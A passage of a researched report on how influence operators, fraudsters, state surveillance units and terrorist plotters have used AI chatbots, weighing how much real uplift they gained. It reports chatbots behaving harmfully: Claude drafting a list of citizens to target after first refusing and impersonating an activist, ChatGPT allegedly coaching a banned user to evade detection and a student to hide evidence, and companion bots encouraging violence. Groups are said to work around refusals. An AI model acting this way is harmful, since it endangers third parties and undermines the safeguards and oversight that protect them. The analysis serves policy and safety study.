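| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Writing or rewriting articles, at least 8,913 in all | Little visible engagement | Two |
| Election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia | Building software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | No sign of spread to real communities | Two |
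| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Writing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience | Three |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Writing plans, manuals and posts | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Writing scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily radio broadcasts and local news outlets | Four |
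| "Dark Clark" | Writing internal reports | Operatives claimed that news outlets had repeated false stories | Five |

A rating describes the whole campaign, not the model's contribution to it. "Dark Clark" rated highest, yet in most cases OpenAI did not see its operators using ChatGPT to write campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators ran a fake research center, and that much of what it published seems to have been original work by local employees who didn't know their employer was Russian. Claude helped to fill airtime in the radio campaign, but the campaign reached real listeners because it used a station that already had an audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had funded that station since 2017.

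OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian content farm that used ChatGPT to write batches of social media posts, which different accounts then published. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that an account's popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI. The posts were not randomly assigned to accounts, but the pattern fits the argument that getting attention is harder than producing text.

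Ratings can also depend on claims that are hard to check. In 2024, OpenAI put the "Newstop Africa" campaign in Category Three, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organizations. By August 2025, the campaign's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that news outlets had cited them. The Malaysian service's dashboard showed millions of views for one official's account. But the operators could also set how many artificial views each target received, so clients may have been paying for fake views.

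Anthropic's account of a campaign for the United Arab Emirates is inconsistent about whether ghostwritten testimony was delivered. In the overview of trends, Anthropic refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In the case study, it describes delivery only as the goal and says it can't confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

Most of these campaigns served governments, parties or paying clients that already had money and staff. They used models to translate, edit and help manage their offices. In the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire. The Bangladeshi campaign is closer to the case of a lone sympathizer, because one man ran it with a program that produced 15 headlines and three stories at a time. The totals in the table represent only about 100 runs of that program. He could not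 have written so much so quickly by hand, but Anthropic doesn't know how many people saw his material because it couldn't identify all the channels that carried it.

Another campaign resembled recruitment more than publishing. People whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, had Claude imitate a real activist in political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to a model. The experiments described earlier tested whether models can play a character, and this campaign relied on one to do so with real people. Anthropic does not report whether the conversations persuaded anyone.

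### A propaganda site before and after AI

In nearly all of these cases, nobody knows what the operators produced before they had a model. One exception is the Russian-backed website described earlier. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) found that after adopting AI tools, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects without becoming less persuasive.

The comparison has a baseline because it covers the same site in both periods. It is weaker than an experiment because the site could have gained money or staff at the same time, or had more news to cover. The survey also gave people the articles to read, so it can't show whether the extra output brought the site more readers.

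### Fraud and extortion

Criminals have used models for some of the work that gangs used to divide among several people. In 2025, extortionists used Claude against at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. That figure counts the organizations targeted, whether or not they paid. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that Claude chose which data to steal, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote the ransom notes.

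Anthropic's 2026 cases include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate took login credentials for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. None of the hacking operations in the report depended on a method new to defenders. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. AI mostly increased the speed of the operations and the number of victims one person could handle.

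The largest fraud case was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The apps claimed that all their users were human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles that customers saw. In two weeks in April 2026, the apps used more than 4,700 invented personas to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 customers, who had to pay once they ran out of free messages. Writing that many messages by hand would have taken about 250 full-time workers, if each wrote two a minute. The studio still hired real people for video calls, because the model couldn't make them.

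The week-long texting experiment described earlier showed that a model could win a stranger's trust. The dating apps show that a business can use this ability on thousands of people at once. Anthropic does not say how much money the customers lost.

OpenAI's cases show a similar division of labor. A group in Cambodia used social media advertisements to attract young Indonesian men to a fake dating service. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted them, and human scammers using ChatGPT took over later. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI considered the advertisements a key reason people responded. Another Cambodian group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT mostly for translation. Translation probably matters a lot, since it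 lets a gang defraud people whose language none of its members speaks well.

Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking and found that 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate what share of criminals use AI. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the tools worked.

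### What cybercriminals tell one another

Hughes and colleagues avoided some of these problems by reading what criminals write to one another. They searched a large archive of underground forums for AI-related terms and found 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers analyzed about 3,200 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 others. They later added discussions up to July 2026.

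The researchers found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners got little from AI coding tools and did better with the ready-made scripts that have circulated on these forums for years. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary tasks and often in their legitimate jobs. Several vendors advertised chatbots built for crime, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned from them or used them to build working tools. The apparent makers of one chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of a general-purpose one.

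Language models had made more of a difference in businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even there, the work took a lot of human effort and often earned only a few hundred dollars a week. Some romance scammers complained that potential victims had become suspicious of automated messages or were turning to chatbots for companionship. A few concluded that real human conversation had become more valuable. If they are right, automation becomes somewhat less effective as more scammers adopt it, because the public grows warier.

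From January 2026, forum members quickly took up Claude for programming, as legitimate companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise, and people who finished a project often failed to make money from it. Hughes and colleagues also found what they call compelling evidence that safeguards on commercial models were slowing beginners down. Forum members had trouble getting around the safeguards, and the open models they used instead were generally slower and worse.

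These conclusions seem to conflict with Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", partly because the two sources cover different people. Anthropic selected its most striking cases, including Russian spies and experienced extortionists. Hughes and colleagues studied the wider population of small-time offenders and left out organized crime groups and governments. Successful criminals also have good reason not to describe their methods on a forum. Hughes and colleagues reply that vendors would gain customers and status by demonstrating real improvements, so some evidence should have surfaced. This argument is reasonable for people who sell to beginners, but it hardly applies to a skilled gang that keeps its tools to itself.

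Both sources suggest that models help skilled and organized offenders most, mainly by speeding up familiar kinds of crime. They differ on beginners, and the forum evidence is stronger there because it includes people who tried and failed, while a company's list of notable cases omits most of them.

Forum discussions could also support a better measure of uplift. In 2023, one seller charged a dollar for each fake nude image of a real woman. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, because people should stop paying for a service once anyone can perform it for free with an ordinary chatbot. A steady price would suggest that the work still takes some skill and that safeguards are having an effect.

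### Governments that watch people

The most ambitious surveillance project in Anthropic's report was in Mali. One consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Claude designed the software and did not read the intercepted messages. One part of the system writes a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had its warrant requirement removed. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't affect the finished system, which runs a local model on local computers.

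Without Claude, Mali could probably have hired a team of engineers to build such a system or bought a commercial one. The system depended on access to the phone networks, which the state controlled and no chatbot could provide. Claude reduced the engineering team to roughly one person, which matters because Mali may have few engineers willing to do this work.

In Iran, two units that Anthropic linked to the security services used 16 Claude accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, and used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that singled out 39 opposition accounts. At five seconds per tweet, a person would need about 216 hours to read them all, or more than five working weeks. Software for mapping social networks existed long before language models, so Claude probably saved the unit time without giving it a new ability. Claude refused explicit requests to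 profile people, but it helped with many requests for surveillance software.

Several Chinese cases involved routine office work. One operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The files recorded scandals and anything else officials could use as leverage. Anthropic says a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month, which once took many teams, but it gives no earlier staffing figures. Another operation, probably run by a government contractor, turned 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into official briefings on dissidents and foreign media. One analyst could read that many articles, so the model's main contribution was writing the briefings in the required format.

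In a more serious case, a user whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a report on people likely to cause unrest. Claude refused at first, but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as close monitoring and coercive questioning. A local state security bureau also wrote a manual on using AI for its daily reports, which suggests it expected to keep using AI for them.

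A model can also supply a skill its user lacks. A Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters there. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and advised the user during conversations, though it declined some of his requests. A government could have assigned an interpreter instead, but interpreters are scarce and take time to vet. Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

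Refusals sometimes made little difference. OpenAI banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The user mainly used ChatGPT to edit these reports. The wider program apparently employed at least hundreds of people, ran thousands of fake accounts and used Chinese models on its own computers.

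Anthropic also has rare evidence of how officials use Chinese models. It accuses two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. One request came from a user probably linked to the Chinese military, who asked for an analysis of one person's movements in footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another came from engineers building a case management system for a city police force, with a tool that compared people's movements with police records. Anthropic competes with both developers, so it has a motive to publicize the accusation. But the requests suggest that Chinese security agencies would have domestic alternatives if American companies blocked all their accounts.

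Private companies sell surveillance too. Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, which used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political leaning. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages against real targets. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes more modest requests from a user, probably in China, who wanted comments and cartoons criticizing American policy and help designing systems to monitor social media.

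### Why a state may gain more than a stalker

These cases fit the earlier argument that a state short of analysts has more to gain from language models than a stalker with one target. The governments used models for programming, translation and report writing that would otherwise have needed more staff. They already had cameras, informants, phone records or police files, and a chatbot can't get such records for a stalker.

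A language model that drafts profiles of people can greatly increase the number an agency produces while saving a stalker only a little time. In an invented example, an agency has 100 analysts who each work 220 days a year and take two days to compile a profile, so it can produce 11,000 profiles a year. If a model writes the first draft and an analyst needs only an hour to check it, the same staff working eight-hour days can produce 176,000. A stalker who saves the same proportion of time on one profile gains less than two days.

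The extra profiles don't automatically lead to more repression, because somebody still has to follow, question or arrest the people in them. A police force that can watch only 50 people closely gains little from a list of 5,000 names. But refusing a passport, blocking an account or rejecting a job application takes hardly any staff. One of the Iranian units used its files to vet candidates for official positions.

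### Anthropic and the US defense department

Democracies must also decide what limits to place on their own agencies' use of language models. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that it had no interest in it, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military lawfully uses a product.

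The disagreement matters because the law treats data differently depending on how the government gets it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Government agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not interpret *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought.

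On that reading, the department could truthfully promise to obey the law and still use a model to combine purchased records into profiles of millions of Americans. Dario Amodei raised this possibility in the statement quoted earlier. The department's position is strongest on who should set the rules, because elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters. Anthropic's position is strongest on what the rules should be, because the courts developed the existing ones when compiling so many records took far more work.

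On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Neither interim ruling decided whether the government may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans.

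OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. After criticism, it announced additional wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. Such a contract binds only its two parties, so the department could still use another company's model or an open-weight one. A law on purchased data would apply regardless of which model an agency used.

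## Plots and attacks in which a chatbot was used

Companies' reports on misuse rarely describe lone attackers. The public usually learns what an attacker asked a chatbot only from police, prosecutors or victims' lawyers, often after people have died. Several research groups now collect these cases.

### How the cases are counted

Tech Against Terrorism, which built the benchmark described earlier, also runs an incident tracker. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to more than 70 deaths".

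The group doesn't say in its announcement how much AI use makes a case "linked". If a gunman asked a chatbot one trivial question and then killed eight people with a gun he already knew how to use, the count could include all eight deaths. The figure therefore measures how deadly some attackers who used AI were, not how many people died because of a model.

Broekaert and Webber (2025) compiled a database of that year's plots and attacks for the publication Militant Wire and describe it in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and secrecy, make images of the planned attack, and refine their tactics in conversation. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, reports at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, not counting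 cases that involve only propaganda.

A case gets into such a collection when an official, a lawyer or the suspect mentions AI and a researcher notices. DW points out that security agencies often don't release this information, so the true number must be higher. Still, known use is uncommon. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 74 extremist or grievance-based attacks and foiled plots in the United States in 2025, and Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union. ICCT's eleven cases would be about 9% of the combined total of 119 even if all had happened in 2025. The comparison is rough because the three organizations define their cases differently.

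### Bombings

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. Seven bystanders were hurt. He had questioned ChatGPT five days earlier, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The CBS News article *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he asked about explosives, where to buy materials and how to get a phone anonymously. The local sheriff called this use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him warnings and information that was already public on the internet.

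OpenAI's reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address how long the soldier would have needed to find the same information without the chatbot. The police account doesn't mention any ordinary web searches by him, which might have helped estimate that time. His Special Forces background also makes him a poor example of a beginner who becomes capable with a chatbot's help.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May also allegedly involved a human helper. The bomber, Guy Bartkus, 25, killed himself, injured numerous people and destroyed the clinic's building. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that he researched explosives in January, nearly four months before the attack. Prosecutors allege that another man who shared his views shipped him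 large quantities of chemicals, stayed with him for two weeks and ran experiments with him in a garage. If so, this man gave Bartkus materials and practice that a chatbot could not have provided.

In the case of Michael Gann, a 55-year-old New Yorker, the chatbot's role is hard to separate from a search engine's. Prosecutors say he built at least seven explosive devices in 2025 and threw at least one from the Williamsburg Bridge onto subway tracks, though nobody was hurt. After his arrest, he told agents that he had wanted to make pyrotechnics and had used AI to learn which chemicals to buy and mix, according to the complaint quoted in the AI Incident Database. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Charged* doesn't mention AI, but it lists 13 ordinary internet searches about explosives and firearms, some on the subject he said he had learned about from AI. His account may be unreliable,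 because a man under arrest has reason to blame a machine, and prosecutors say he lied to the agents about what he had done with his supplies.

In May 2026, Indian investigators filed a charge sheet over a bombing in Delhi the previous November that had killed more than a dozen people. According to the CSIS brief by Byman and Subrahmanian, the investigators reportedly say in it that the main accused, whom they linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned about making a device from both YouTube and ChatGPT. The passage quoted in the brief is about a rocket, but the Delhi bomb exploded in a car, so it isn't clear that anything he learned from ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

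### Teenage suspects

The public record on teenage suspects is thinner, partly because courts protect minors. The Jerusalem Post reports on the indictment of a 16-year-old from Tira, Israel, who allegedly broke into a police station with a knife in March 2025 and raised it toward an officer. He is said to have discussed options and methods with ChatGPT before choosing. The indictment, as reported, connects ChatGPT only to that choice, and the chatbot might have steered him toward a more or less dangerous plan.

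In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates in May 2025 after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says he also used AI to prepare for the attack. But GNET wrote that September that the specific effect of AI was difficult to determine in this case, as in the Las Vegas and New York cases. A stabbing requires very little information, and a manifesto mainly affects how an attacker explains himself afterward.

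Police in the Sarthe region of France arrested a 17-year-old for planning attacks. OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks*, a short AI-written summary, states that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and that he and his lawyer confirmed its influence on his radicalization and planning. This is weak evidence of the chatbot's role, since a defense lawyer may hope that blaming it will lead to a lighter sentence. When Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they said only that he had allegedly used AI in its "potential planning".

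### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother, her 11-year-old brother and six people at a local school, wounded 27 others and then killed herself. She had exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (2026).

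Survivors, victims' relatives and the province are suing OpenAI. Their amended complaint of December 2026, summarized in ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), quotes from the logs. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT advised the shooter on firearms, wrote a mock news story based on her wish to kill, helped her solve a problem with part of her weapon, and predicted that reaching a specific death toll would bring her notoriety and worshippers. If the quotations are fair, the help with her weapon matters most for the argument about uplift, because it is the kind of interactive troubleshooting that Klempner says a manual can't provide.

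OpenAI says the quotations are selective. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it told the court that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her requests and had suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. If half of the 29,000 messages were hers, ChatGPT refused about one in eight. Many of the others were presumably harmless, and the refusals don't cancel out a few answers that helped her. But the quoted answers could also be a tiny and unrepresentative part of the whole. Much of the record is now public, so outsiders can check both descriptions, which is rarely possible.

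She also had a human confidante. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, saying that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. They say she also agreed not to call the police, even after Van Rootselaar told her about the first two killings. On their account, the woman did not lose her nerve or report the plot. People who fear that chatbots will replace accomplices assume that a human accomplice might.

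OpenAI adds that newer versions of ChatGPT discouraged her from using it. According to a Chinese report on the court filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), the company says she complained about the new model after a series of guarded answers and said she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This suggests that stricter safeguards can drive a determined user away. It doesn't show that they reduced the danger, because she may have found what she wanted elsewhere, which OpenAI can't tell from its logs.

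### Chatbots as encouragement

Some chatbots may have done more to strengthen a person's resolve than to supply information. In the best-known case, which predates ChatGPT, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. That month he had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion chatbot he had created on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023 a British judge sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a psychiatric hospital.

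Chail was psychotic and had already applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family, so the chatbot did not give him the idea, but it may well have made him more determined. It praised him, which a search engine would not have done. A fairer comparison is with a friend or an online forum, where people might have encouraged him but someone might also have called the police.

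The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, makes a much stronger claim in his lawsuit against Google over its chatbot Gemini. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint says Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two were in love, and that he had to lead a war to free it. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a further allegation that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the chatbot supplied the motive as well as the encouragement, which would make the case very different from Chail's.

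A chatbot can also give both encouragement and practical help. A woman suing OpenAI says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false clinical-style reports, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her complaint as saying that he could not otherwise have produced such documents at that volume and speed. Her claim about uplift is at least specific, and it is plausible because few stalkers have the skill to write in a clinical style.

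Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that chatbots could fuel radicalization, and an article for GNET questioned his evidence. Newer cases have not settled whether he is right. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. She thinks it may instead lead people to violence faster by validating grievances they already have.

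### When a company sees the warning signs

Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the attack over scenarios involving gun violence, and chose not to tell the police although some of its safety staff urged it to. She then opened another account. According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT about the ban, and it advised her on how to avoid detection in future.

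EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers had looked for "credible and imminent planning" and concluded that her conversations did not meet that standard. Companies need some threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose a company flags 50,000 accounts a year for violent talk and ten of the users later attack someone (both figures are invented). Reporting every account would give the police 5,000 names for each future attacker, and officers would visit many people who planned no attack, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

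That argument is weaker in this case because specialists had already read the conversations. The complaint says they twice recommended referring the account to the Canadian police. A company could report only the accounts its own threat assessors want to refer, which would be far fewer. It could also try harder to keep banned users out, and one of the suits asks for a court order requiring that, according to Newsday.

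In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI also said it had improved how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects repeat offenders. In court, though, it denies that it had any legal obligation to act. It argues that a chatbot company does not have the duty to warn that psychotherapists can have when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It has given a similar answer to a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

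The Tumbler Ridge litigation has grown to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. If the courts find a duty to warn, companies will probably report many more users, and some people may stop discussing their violent thoughts on services that keep records.

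An earlier warning did work in Florida. A 25-year-old bank analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, whom he was already stalking. According to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), OpenAI's safety systems detected the messages, and the information reached the FBI and local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His plan was easier to recognize as a threat than general fantasies about shootings because it concerned one identifiable woman. Nobody knows whether he would have carried it out, so there is no proof that the report saved a life. Nor is there proof in the other cases that a chatbot caused a death.

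### Chat records as evidence

The Florida case is unusual because the chats came first. In most of the others, something else alerted the authorities.

| Case | What alerted the authorities | When they learned of the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | The explosion | After the attack |
| Palm Springs | The explosion | After the attack |
| Manhattan | A tip about the suspect's online orders | After the arrest, from the suspect |
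| Tumbler Ridge | The attack | After the attack, from OpenAI |
| Florida | OpenAI's detection of the messages | Before any attack |

WABC's *Man facing federal charges in alleged homemade bomb plot* (2025) reports the tip about Gann's orders. His case shows that buying materials can expose a plotter even when his research doesn't.

Chat logs can prevent a crime only if somebody acts on them in time, and in most of these cases they were used to reconstruct one afterward. They can be very useful for that because people tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that a Missouri student who had damaged 17 vehicles asked ChatGPT what to do next, and it advised him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence. The conversation became part of the police file, and he pleaded guilty.

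Access to such records is increasingly disputed. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI also asked the court to keep the quoted conversations sealed, citing privacy, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on December 3 but kept tactical advice and instructions for making weapons secret (Faisal 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). This protects the public from the most dangerous passages, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing them with what a search engine would have found, as they would need to do to estimate uplift.

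### What case files cannot settle

Even a complete transcript does not show what the same person would have done without a model, which is the most important fact. Plaintiffs in one of the Florida State suits allege that the gunman could not have carried out his attack without ChatGPT. That claim would need strong proof, because mass shootings happened often before chatbots existed. OpenAI usually answers that the information was already public, but this assumes that the attacker would have looked for it, found it and understood it, which nobody observed either.

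The files also omit many people. A plotter who ran an open-weight model on his own computer may leave no record with any company, which makes chatbots look less dangerous than they are. One who gave up after a chatbot refused him or urged him to get help will rarely appear in a court case, which makes chatbots look more dangerous than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Court records from Europe, North America, Israel and India are also poor evidence about organized groups in places where few cases reach a courtroom.

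More than a billion people now use AI, so the number of plots involving a chatbot will rise whether or not chatbots increase the risk of attacks. Suppose there are 100 plots a year, and plotters use chatbots as often as everyone else does. If the share of people who use a chatbot for everyday research rises from 10% to 40%, the number of plots involving one will rise from 10 to 40, with no change in the total. A headline reporting a fourfold rise in AI-assisted plots would be accurate, but the rise would not be evidence of uplift.

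In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Paul Gill and colleagues studied 223 people convicted of terrorism offenses in Britain and found evidence that 61% had gone online in connection with their radicalization or attack. That figure doesn't show that the internet caused their offenses. They also found that people who acted within a cell or met other extremists in person were more likely to have learned online than those who didn't. Online research mostly accompanied human contact, as chatbot use seems to have done in Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge.

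Researchers could learn more from the files by recording whether a chatbot was used in each known plot, then comparing the share of plots that ended in an attack with and without one. In ISD's American data, 39 of the 74 incidents (53%) ended in an attack. A higher rate among chatbot users would suggest that the help mattered, although these users may also be younger and more solitary, and lone plotters are harder to catch. There are still too few cases for this comparison. If chatbots made no difference and the true rate was 53%, a group of eleven plots could easily include from three to nine attacks by chance.

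## What former fighters and extremist groups say

The best evidence on organized armed groups, which seldom appear in court records, comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. Boko Haram's insurgency has killed about 43,000 people and displaced some 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Juelich's report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, published on July 10, 2026, describes a group that used chatbots much more, and for more dangerous purposes, than most researchers had thought.

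### Who talked, and about which years

Boko Haram has two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of these factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports. Juelich told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that she had worked on the group for almost a decade but still had to build a lot of trust before people would discuss AI.

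Commanders and technicians were the right people to ask. A random sample of former fighters would have been impossible to recruit, and many of them would have had nothing to report because the factions kept chatbots away from the lower ranks. But the accounts of commanders and technicians can't show what share of Boko Haram's members used AI, or what share of its attacks involved AI.

The fighters' accounts run from 2023 to early or mid-2025, Juelich says in *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026). Only one person could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, so nearly everything in the study concerns chatbots that companies have since replaced. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Juelich held the interviews over the year before publication. Small Wars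 Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) instead dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but those seem to be the years the fighters were describing.

### Training, units and restricted access

Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives had visited repeatedly and taught selected commanders to use chatbots. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers demonstrated the tools with a projector, supplied laptops with encryption software, set up accounts and gave further help online. The trainers came mainly from France, Libya, Iraq and Afghanistan, according to wPolityce.pl's *AI w służbie Boko Haram* (2026). Former members of JAS said their faction had learned from different jihadist contacts.

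The report infers that the Islamic State has probably trained its other affiliates too, because the group spreads technical skills across its branches. That is plausible, since armed groups have long passed on weapons skills this way, but interviews in northeastern Nigeria can't confirm it.

Both factions then set up AI units, typically of five to 20 people. One former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room, according to Dominican Republic Post's *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera. The units included engineers and weapons specialists. They used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained other people.

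Fighters below the middle ranks had to pass their questions up to someone with access. Juelich says the factions restrict phones and the internet in much the same way, because they rely heavily on coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers. As a result, few people in either faction could have told an outsider in detail how it used AI.

### What they asked, and what it cost them

The fighters said they had used chatbots before, during and after attacks. Previously, when they captured unfamiliar equipment, they asked contacts abroad and waited for an answer or a visiting trainer. With a chatbot, they could identify the equipment and learn how to maintain it the same day. They also asked about logistics, secrecy and the design of explosives, and several said their bombs had become more powerful. The chatbots sometimes refused, but trained users described the refusals as manageable.

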